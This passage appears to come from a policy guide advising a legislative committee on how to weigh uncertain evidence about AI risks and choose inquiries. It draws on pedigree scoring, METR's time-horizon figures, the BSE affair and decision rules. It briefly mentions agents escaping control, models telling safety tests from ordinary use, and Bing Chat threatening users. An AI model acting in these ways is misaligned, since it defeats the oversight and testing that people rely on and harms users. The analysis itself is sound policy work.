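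Problems can also move. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the danger to health was unacceptable although the evidence was still inconclusive. They call dioxin, by contrast, a "yo-yo risk" because experts kept revising their view of the danger up and down.

The diagram is more useful for dividing up a single question. On AI companions, for instance, the committee could let researchers measure children's daily use and invite parents and teenagers to discuss what counts as harm. The diagram is not much help in sorting the committee's list. Questions usually reach a legislature because people disagree about them, so all eight probably belong in the outer zone.

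### From truth to fitness for purpose

In the outer zone, advisers try to make sure that the evidence is good enough for the decision, rather than trying to establish the truth before anyone decides. The European Environment Agency, which studied a century of environmental and health warnings, suggests stating openly what standard of evidence is required. Its *Twelve late lessons* lists several standards, from "scientifically based suspicion" through "reasonable grounds for concern" and the balance of evidence to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A committee could require reasonable grounds for concern to open an inquiry, and the balance of evidence to recommend a costly law.

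Funtowicz and Ravetz want people to check the quality of research by examining its process, its product, the people who did it and the purposes it serves, rather than only reading the final paper. Someone checking a company's safety test of its own model would ask how the company chose the tasks, whether the result is correct, who ran the test, and whether the company needed a pass to release the model.

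Post-normal science also extends peer review beyond specialists to include other people with a stake in the answer, forming an "extended peer community." Residents near a polluting factory, for example, may notice symptoms that researchers miss, and they have a strong reason to examine official reassurances.

### Recording where a number came from

NUSAP is Funtowicz and Ravetz's system for describing the quality of a number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. People usually quote only the numeral and the unit. The spread is the range of ordinary error, such as a confidence interval. The assessment is a judgement about reliability, including errors that make the figure consistently too high or too low. The pedigree rates how people produced the number and therefore how far others can rely on it.

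A spread alone can mislead. Funtowicz and Ravetz quote the statistician J. C. Bailar, who thought random variation in large policy problems tended to be small compared with other uncertainties. A survey of 10,000 firms could give a very narrow interval for jobs lost to AI, but the estimate could still be badly wrong if managers did not know why they had cut staff.

Funtowicz describes the pedigree as a matrix with a column for each stage in producing or using the information. Each column contains a ranked list of descriptions. Jeroen van der Sluijs of Utrecht University and colleagues published a well-known version in 2005. The following table simplifies four of its criteria.

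| Score | Proxy: does it measure what we want to know? | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exactly | Many direct measurements | Best available practice | Independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Closely | A few direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Independent measurements of something similar |
| 2 | It is well correlated | Calculations from other data | Acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | Measurements that are not independent |
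| 1 | It is weakly correlated | Educated guesses | New, with unknown reliability | Weak and indirect checks |
| 0 | The link is unclear | Speculation | No visible rigour | None |

### Scoring two AI figures

The 25% estimate comes from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The 12-hour figure is METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Newer models can do more, but METR has published an unusually full account of the errors in this result. Here are both figures in NUSAP form:

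| Part | Catastrophe estimate | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 25 | 12 |
| Unit | Percentage chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Hours a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time |
| Spread | The sceptical group's estimate was 0.1% | Roughly 6 to 24 hours |
| Assessment | Nobody knows how far off it may be, or in which direction | Probably somewhat too high, and much too high for untidy real work |
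| Pedigree | 4 out of 16 | 8 out of 16 |

The pedigree scores are illustrative, and another scorer might reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Criterion | Catastrophe estimate | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1: the forecasters' confidence stands in for the likelihood | 2: tidy software tasks stand in for what agents can do in general |
| Empirical basis | 1: educated guesses, with no past cases | 3: direct measurements on about 230 tasks |
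| Method | 2: careful debate, but experts disagree about whether it works for such questions | 2: a published method, but other reasonable methods give different results |
| Validation | 0: forecasters have nothing to compare it with | 1: comparisons with real work are indirect, and the results differ widely |

A number with a low score may still be correct, but it is weak support for a law that depends on it. The totals also hide useful details because they treat all four criteria as equally important. The committee should publish the score for each criterion and have several people with different views of AI do the scoring. If one person gives a figure a 0 and another gives it a 3, their reasons will probably be more informative than the average.

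Scores also depend on the question. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its proxy score might rise to 3 for a question about software weaknesses. For a question about job displacement, it might fall to 1, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

### How much weight METR's figure can bear

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

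*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. If *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 0.6, which is close to what METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours, a tenth of its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which agents typically finish several times faster than people. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone.

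METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much modelling choices affect the 12-hour estimate. The largest uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the set, and this alone often means the true figure could be half or twice as large. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' results by up to 35%. Leaving out tasks that are publicly available online reduces the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, though Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them. The human times are also uncertain. When one person completes a task, METR expects their time to be within a factor of about three of the true length in only 80% of cases.

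Outsiders have also checked the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the estimated speed of improvement changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, which shows that not every correction lowers the figure. A committee can therefore rely more on the rate of growth than on any single model's score.

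Even the rate of progress on METR's chart needs careful interpretation, because gains that look equal can differ a good deal in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

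The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with a clear test of success, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the task lengths estimated on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve a low pedigree score, because Naam had to convert the estimates from another index and some office tasks may be impossible for anyone. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion errors alone.

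By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and others that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. They rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement therefore seems to be improving, but from a lower starting point.

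For the committee's inquiry into agents, the evidence shows that agents can do far more software work than they could a year ago. It is too weak to justify a legal limit at a particular number of hours, because a model could pass or fail depending on which curve an analyst chose.

### How a Dutch agency adopted the approach

In January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at the Dutch institute for public health and the environment (RIVM), accused the institute in the newspaper *Trouw* of relying on computer models it had hardly checked against measurements. RIVM suspended him, but the accusation led to a long public argument and a debate in parliament.

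The environmental assessment agency, then part of RIVM, asked van der Sluijs, Ravetz and others to help write its guidance on uncertainty, and introduced the guidance in 2003. A project team starts with a short checklist and uses longer questionnaires only where it finds a problem. The questions cover how the team has framed the problem, whom it has involved, what it has chosen to measure, how good the available knowledge is, which uncertainties matter most and how to report them. In 2007, the agency added guidance on involving outsiders.

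Van der Sluijs and colleagues also developed a diagram for deciding what to study next. Analysts plot each input to a calculation by its pedigree and by how strongly it affects the result. Inputs with a poor pedigree deserve research first if they strongly affect the result, and can wait if they have little effect. A legislative committee could make a rough version on paper. If its view of job displacement depends mainly on how fast firms reorganise, and the only evidence on that is a few executives' guesses, it should spend its time on that question rather than on refining the count of current redundancies.

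Arthur Petersen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the agency, reviewed the change in 2011. They found more openness to other ways of working but thought the agency was still at an early stage. The guidance did not prevent ordinary mistakes. In 2010 the agency admitted that it had wrongly told the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 55% of the Netherlands lay below sea level, which the panel then reported. The correct figure was 26%, and another 29% was at risk of river flooding.

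### Recruiting an extended peer community

A committee can recruit people because they know something useful or because they have no particular stake in the answer. Funtowicz and Ravetz mainly have in mind people with useful knowledge. They cite Lyme disease, where residents noticed a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors did, which led researchers to an illness they had not known about.

For an inquiry into automated decisions, the committee could ask welfare advice charities, trade unions and appeal tribunals to suggest claimants and caseworkers to take part. It should pay these participants for their time and give them the same documents as the expert witnesses. They could check whether official figures match their experience, point out unmeasured harms and propose better questions. If a department reports that an official reviews every decision an AI system makes, for example, a caseworker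 may know that each review lasts ten seconds.

People with direct experience are often committed to one side, and those who volunteer may not be typical. A panel chosen to reflect the population is a better way to find out what the public would think after hearing the arguments. The panel will know less about how a system works in practice, so the committee may need both groups.

Denmark's consensus conferences are the best-known example of such panels. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held its first in 1987, on genetic engineering. The board typically chose about 14 volunteers of different ages, occupations and regions who had no professional connection with the subject. The volunteers met for two weekends to learn the basics and write questions for experts. They also helped choose which experts the board invited.

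The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. Experts answered the panel's questions and the panel cross-examined them. The panel then wrote its conclusions, often late into the night, and read them out the next day. Experts could correct factual mistakes but could not change the conclusions.

After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament excluded projects on genetically modified animals from a national research programme, as the panel had wanted. Members might have done so anyway, because many Danes already disliked the idea. But the conference's link with parliament probably helped. A similar British conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, held outside the formal policy process, had little visible effect on policy. The Danish government later withdrew the board's public funding, and the board continued as an independent foundation from 2012.

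The Danish design suits the committee because it starts with the questions. A lay panel on AI companions might care more about whether the company can change the "friend" overnight, or charge users more to keep it, than about how many hours children spend with a chatbot.

### Citizens' panels on AI

During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, 60 randomly chosen people met for three weekends between February and April to discuss AI. They heard from experts, deliberated in groups and wrote recommendations for policymakers. Negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel was poorly timed to influence it. The panel could still inform how governments applied the law, but it is hard to identify a rule that changed because of it.

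An earlier British project had a clearer effect. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and health researchers in Greater Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions, if it could not do both. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

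The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, were already writing guidance on explaining AI decisions. The guidance, published in 2020, used the juries' finding that the need for an explanation depends on the context. The officials who would use the juries' answer had commissioned the work before making up their minds, an advantage the Belgian panel did not have with the AI Act. Unlike a Danish panel, however, the jurors did not write the main question, so they could not easily reply that recruiters should not use such a system at all.

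Neither project tests whether a panel can choose among dangers as different as biological weapons and election interference. The committee could test this cheaply by giving a panel the list of eight questions, asking what is missing, and then asking which three matter most.

### Objections and replies

Critics are largely right that post-normal science describes a difficult situation without offering a way to decide. Funtowicz and Ravetz call for dialogue among all sides, but they give no rule for ending it or for judging from a pedigree score whether the evidence is sufficient. They would reply that the approach checks the evidence that goes into a decision and leaves the decision to politics. A committee can reasonably divide the work this way if it does not expect the dialogue to produce a ranking. It should set a closing date for the dialogue and announce in advance that its members will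 vote.

Well-funded interests could also take over the extended peer community. Andrea Saltelli, a statistician sympathetic to the approach, gives the example of ethicists who found themselves isolated when discussing AI ethics in a room full of industry representatives. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a similar experience on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published ethics guidelines in 2019. By his count, only four of its 52 members were ethicists. The group had considered "red lines" that AI must never cross, but the final text called them "critical concerns".

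Capture is also a problem for ordinary expert committees, and a well-chosen wider membership can make capture harder. Organisers can limit the seats for each interest, publish members' funding, and have a panel chosen by lot question the experts instead of joining them on the committee. The European case also suggests that a captured advisory group does not necessarily determine the final law, since the AI Act later banned social scoring, one of the practices Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

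The most troubling objection is that talk of uncertainty and "quality" can help people cast doubt on sound science. If every number has a weak point, anyone can demand more checks before the government acts. A tobacco company executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and opponents of climate policy and vaccination have used similar tactics.

Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that traditional science remains relevant and that post-normal science is "not merely politics or public participation". A pedigree table also helps to separate strong claims from weak ones. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer would score 3 or 4 on most criteria, because researchers have confirmed it in large studies by independent methods. But the reply fails if people apply the table only to warnings. A company that wants to delay regulation could commission a detailed critique of every study showing harm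 and never examine its own claim that a product is safe. A committee should therefore score reassuring claims by the same criteria as alarming ones, as Britain's response to mad cow disease shows.

### Mad cow disease in Britain

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. They soon suspected that the cause was cattle feed containing the remains of other animals, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. It also asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, to assess the danger. None of the four specialised in spongiform encephalopathies.

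In their February 1989 report, Southwood's group considered it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health. Sheep in Britain had suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, for more than 200 years without apparent harm to people who ate them. But the group added that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

The report's main conclusion would have had a poor pedigree. The group used a sheep disease as a proxy for a cattle disease and had no direct evidence about people. Nobody could test the conclusion for years because such diseases develop slowly. It might have scored 1 for proxy, 1 for empirical basis, 2 for method and 0 for validation, for a total of 4, the same as the estimate of AI catastrophe. The conclusion was a sensible guess in 1989, but it needed testing.

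The government was slow to test its assumptions about BSE. According to the European Environment Agency, officials assumed that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but researchers began to check this only in 1989 and eventually found that cows could. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, then the favoured explanation for BSE, did not begin until 1996. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle people were eating. Throughout this time the government kept saying there was no evidence of harm, even though nobody was looking for evidence in these cases.

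In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, also tried to reassure the public by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The EU banned exports of British beef within days. The new form of the disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

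In October 2000, an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. But they were so anxious to prevent an overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. People felt betrayed in 1996 and lost trust in what the government said about risk. The inquiry also found that others had repeatedly cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty, leaving out the warning about extremely serious implications.

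The government had missed practical knowledge too. In November 1989 it banned the use in human food of the cattle organs most likely to carry infection, including the spinal cord. It assumed that slaughterhouse workers would remove the whole cord. They sometimes left pieces attached, and machines that stripped the last scraps of meat from backbones could mix these pieces into cheap meat products. A slaughter-line worker could have explained the problem in 1989, but the government did not ban this use of cattle backbones until December 1995.

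Feed mills had a similar weakness because many used the same equipment for cattle feed and for pig and poultry feed, which could still contain the banned material. Officials had underestimated the effect of traces, and a later experiment showed that an amount the size of a peppercorn could infect a cow.

But no slaughterman or farmer knew whether BSE could infect people. The European Environment Agency distinguishes institutional ignorance, where somebody has the information but the decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. An extended peer community can help with institutional ignorance, as it could have done with spinal cords. Only research could reduce the societal ignorance about BSE, and officials in 1989 might have used a pedigree score to see which research was most urgent.

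The government's actions were also better than its public statements. It introduced both the feed ban and the organ ban without proof of danger to people, and the organ ban went further than Southwood's group had recommended. Together the bans probably prevented many infections. Weak evidence later misled people in the opposite direction too. In 2000, epidemiologists calculated that the final number of human cases could be anywhere from 63 to 136,000. The range accurately reflected how little anyone knew, but a newspaper that printed only the higher number would have made the same kind of mistake as the ministers who quoted only half of Southwood's conclusion.

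The AI committee should scrutinise reassurances too. If a company testifies that none of its agents has ever escaped control, the committee should ask who was looking for escapes, how they would have recognised one, and how many of the agents' actions they examined. It should put the same questions to the company's former engineers and to customers who use the agents every day.

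## Ranking the questions and choosing between study and action

After judging its evidence, a committee still has to pick three questions from eight and decide, for each of the three, whether to study the danger further or recommend a law immediately. Past false alarms and missed warnings offer some guidance on how cautious it should be.

### How often governments act on false alarms

Missed warnings are well documented and make up most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings. The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to suggest cases of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable examples. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, collected 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation, most of them from a few publications.

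A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but decisions to study a danger further did not.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
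| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four false alarms were American. The government began mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, but the expected epidemic never came. It required warning labels on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not operate in people. It was slow to let companies irradiate food to kill bacteria, although reviews found such food safe. In 1971 it had more corn planted because it wrongly expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest.

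*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the study, concluded that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion because more than a third of the cases were unsettled. If governments had regulated all of these and research later cleared them all, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36. Some cases may also be missorted in the other direction, since the unsettled group includes mad cow disease, which certainly killed people.

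Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the study's criteria label many uncertain risks as real. For example, Hansen and colleagues treated an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. The response to a real risk can also be excessive. Acid rain damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but most American forests had no known damage, and the study did not assess whether the controls were worth their cost.

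Excluding scares that did not lead to regulation is a particular problem for a committee choosing inquiries. No government withdrew the MMR vaccine, so that scare does not count as a false alarm, although many British parents refused the vaccine for their children. By the same definition, an AI inquiry that frightened people for no reason or wasted a year of staff time would not count either.

Above all, the 88 cases are a collection of complaints. To find out how often warnings prove false, researchers would have to list every warning regulators received in a given year and follow all of them. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that slow procedures and the threat of industry lawsuits stop many weakly supported rules from being adopted. If so, the four false alarms come from governments that usually demanded strong evidence, and governments that demanded less would probably have had more.

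The study works better as evidence against the claim that unnecessary regulation is known to be common. Critics of regulation had strong reasons to look for clear cases, and few of the examples they found hold up.

### Precaution and its critics

People who worry most about missed warnings often appeal to the precautionary principle. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the European Environment Agency's version, governments should not use uncertainty to justify inaction if they have plausible evidence of serious harm.

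In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Applied to AI, it would forbid developing a powerful system that might escape control. It would also forbid stopping the work, because patients might die waiting for drugs that the system could have helped discover. A US National Academies publication lists related assumptions behind cautious standards, such as that regulators can remove a hazard without creating significant new risks.

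This defeats the strict version, but many supporters of precaution hold the milder version that the agency recommends, which rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular ban. Hansen and Tickner also want regulators to compare several courses of action, and their case of nitrites in bacon shows why. Nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the US government kept nitrites, lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals.

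Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to take precautions than about how plausible a danger must be to justify them. That threshold depends on how much harm would result from taking unnecessary precautions or failing to take necessary ones.

### When a study is worth more than a rule

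Suppose a danger would cost society 1,000 units if it is real and nothing if it is not. A rule would cost 150 units in either case and would remove 80% of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the expected costs are:

- **without the rule:** 1,000*p*
- **with the rule:** 150 + 200*p*

The rule is cheaper when 800*p* is greater than 150, that is, when *p* is above 18.75%. A committee that demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt would wait far too long in this example.

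Now suppose the committee could first order a perfect study, which always reveals the truth. It would adopt the rule only if the danger were real, so its expected cost would fall to 350*p*. The value of information is how much the committee can expect to gain by answering a question before it decides. Here it is the expected cost of the best choice without a study, minus 350*p*.

Studies can be wrong, so the last column of the table shows the value of a study that detects 80% of real dangers but also reports a danger in 20% of the cases where none exists.

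| Probability that the danger is real | Best choice without a study | Expected cost without a study | Value of a perfect study | Value of a fallible study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No rule | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| 10% | No rule | 100 | 65 | 25 |
| 18.75% | Either | 187.5 | About 122 | About 73 |
| 90% | Rule | 330 | 15 | 0 |

A study is worth most when the committee is close to undecided, because the result is then most likely to prevent a serious mistake. If the danger has a 2% chance of being real, the fallible study is worth nothing because the committee would ignore its result. Out of 1,000 suspected dangers with that probability, 20 would be real and the study would detect 16 of them, but it would also raise 196 false alarms. Even after an alarm, the danger would have only a 7.5% chance of being real, which is too low to justify the rule. The study is also worth nothing at 90%, because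 the committee would adopt the rule whatever it found.

Waiting can also increase the expected loss. If the danger is 90% likely and waiting for a perfect study would forfeit a tenth of the rule's benefit, the expected loss is 387 from waiting and 330 from acting at once. A committee in that position should adopt the rule and continue its research afterwards.

Changing the size of the harm can reverse the advice. If the harm would cost 100,000 units instead of 1,000, and the rule still cost 150 and prevented 80% of the harm, the committee should act at any probability above 0.19%. But a rule strong enough to prevent that much harm would probably cost far more than 150.

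As with the estimates of existential catastrophe, members need to settle their disagreement about the probability only if their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold.

### Finding questions that would change people's minds

A study has this kind of value only if its answer could affect what the committee does. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way to look for such questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) began with human extinction caused by AI before 2100 and asked which earlier events would change people's forecasts of it.

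Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of the outcome, then named events, usually at three dates along the way, that would greatly change that estimate. For each event, the interviewer asked for a new estimate assuming the event had happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how one event would change the forecast. The researchers turned these events into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own forecasts.

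An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a great deal. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. The second was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or access to services on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. That event is close to what the committee's members mean by a loss of democratic accountability.

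The best question captured only 6.34% of the maximum possible score, so forecasters would expect the answer to remove about a sixteenth of their uncertainty. The comparison with the websites was also a fairly easy test, because the websites do not choose questions for this purpose. Only eight people rated the questions, often spending less than a minute on each, and most of the experts interviewed were already worried about AI. McCaslin and colleagues found the process laborious and suggest shorter interviews with one or two questions each, which a committee could manage.

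McCaslin and colleagues also call their measure "value of information", but it measures the expected change in people's beliefs rather than the expected improvement in a decision. In the earlier example, a finding that raised the probability of harm from 2% to 10% would change beliefs considerably but still not justify the rule. A committee that uses the method should therefore ask each witness which policy they would change if the event happened.

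### Three decision rules and three answers

The committee also needs a way to compare its questions when members disagree about the future. Suppose its staff score how useful each of three possible inquiries would be if AI progress slows, continues at its present pace, or accelerates. The scores below are invented, and the last three columns apply different decision rules to them.

| Inquiry | Slowed | Continued | Accelerated | Worst result | Largest regret | Weighted average |
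|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Job displacement | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 11.25 |
| Discrimination | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 5.75 |

A committee that wants the best worst case chooses the inquiry into discrimination, because it never scores below 4. This rule suits people who want some benefit whatever happens, but it doesn't account for how much they might give up in other futures.

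Regret is how far the chosen option's score falls below the best score available in whichever future occurs. If the committee chooses job displacement and progress slows, its regret is 5, because discrimination would have scored 8 instead of 3. Its regret is zero if progress continues and 5 if progress accelerates. Every other inquiry could lead to a regret greater than 5, so a committee that wants to minimize its largest possible regret chooses job displacement.

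In the weighted average, acceleration has a 50% chance and each of the other two futures has 25%, so loss of control narrowly ranks first. If members split the remaining probability equally between the other two futures, loss of control ranks above job displacement whenever the chance of acceleration is above about 47%.

Loss of control's narrow lead also depends on the staff's scores. If the staff gave it 19 instead of 20 under acceleration, its average would fall to 11 and job displacement would rank first. The committee should test such small changes before it trusts any ranking.

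A less obvious weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose staff add an inquiry into biological weapons with scores of 1, 2 and 23. The best score under acceleration is now 23, so the largest regret for job displacement rises from 5 to 8. Loss of control becomes the choice because its largest regret is still 7, while that of biological weapons is 10. A committee that uses regret should therefore settle its list of questions before anyone scores them.

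No calculation can show which of the three rules is right, because the choice depends on values, such as whether avoiding the worst outcome matters more than getting the best average result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every tool for scoring AI policies contains value choices in what it measures, how it weights the parts and how it presents the results, so its designers should make those choices visible. The committee could do this by choosing a rule before it sees the scores, or by publishing the ranking under all three. In this example, job displacement ranks first or second under every rule, which is a good reason to include it if the committee has room for more than one inquiry.

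### Irreversible harm, useful inquiries and other bodies

A single score can hide reasons members would want to discuss. They might ask how hard the harm would be to undo, whether an inquiry could find anything useful, and whether another body is already doing the work. The answers below are judgements about the committee's eight questions.

| Question | How hard would the harm be to undo? | What could an inquiry find out in six months? | Who else could investigate? |
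|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cryptography | Companies can repair flaws but cannot make stolen data secret again | How quickly hospitals and utilities install repairs | Security agencies |
| Biological weapons | Deaths are permanent, and an outbreak may spread | Whether firms that sell DNA check their customers | Security services and AI testers |
| Loss of control | Possibly permanent | Who could notice and stop a disobedient agent | AI testers and government AI institutes |
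| Job displacement | Many workers can recover, but some never regain their earnings | Which junior jobs are disappearing | Statistics offices |
| AI companions and children | Uncertain, and children cannot repeat their childhood | What companies know about heavy users | Child safety regulators |
| Discrimination | Courts can compensate people who find out about it | Which public bodies use these systems, and with what results | Equality and data protection regulators |
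| Concentration of power | Hard, once government depends on a few firms | Which public services already depend on them | Competition authorities |
| False information in elections | Courts rarely overturn an election | What circulated before the last election | Election authorities |

Irreversible harm is a reason to act earlier, because a committee that waits too long cannot correct its mistake afterwards. For example, a developer that has let people download a model cannot recall it. But rules can also be hard to reverse once companies and officials have adapted to them. If two rules offer similar protection, the committee should usually prefer the one that is easier to repeal.

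A grave danger may still be a poor subject for an inquiry if nobody can learn much about it in the time available. The committee can often avoid this by studying a smaller part of the problem, as it does with its compromise question about who could notice and stop a disobedient agent.

Policymakers can easily overestimate how much other bodies have covered. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left out bias and privacy, which the previous edition had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks and complement work such as that of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). But an international review of research is unlikely to reveal how one country's welfare department screens claimants. A legislature may be able to demand the department's records, so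 its committees may have reason to examine discrimination even if the UN panel also covers it.

A committee that cares most about irreversible harm might choose biological weapons, loss of control and concentration of power. One that wants findings it can use quickly might prefer software weaknesses, job displacement and discrimination. Both choices are reasonable, provided the committee tells the public which consideration it put first.

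### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between study and action as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

The dilemma is harder for some questions than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and software weaknesses robust, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future AI capabilities. Waiting does not always improve the evidence. They report that AI models can increasingly tell a test from ordinary use, which makes safety tests less informative.

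*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading when the danger is a rare disaster. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

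Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, documenting how to shut a system down and protecting whistleblowers.

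Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, is among the best-known supporters of evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments make major policy commitments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani argues that policymakers need both rigorous evidence, produced by transparent and repeatable methods, and scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts as that evidence accumulates. Bommasani counts theory and simulations as possible sources of evidence, along with tests and observations of AI in use.

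Bommasani calls for researchers to pursue evidence and consensus aggressively, rather than advising governments to wait. The paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, organise the search for agreement. It also recommends learning from the UN's climate panel, whose authors discuss their differences instead of voting and use standard terms for any remaining uncertainty. This could help a committee distinguish settled findings from one expert's opinion, but it would take years, and agreement among scientists would not settle disputes about values.

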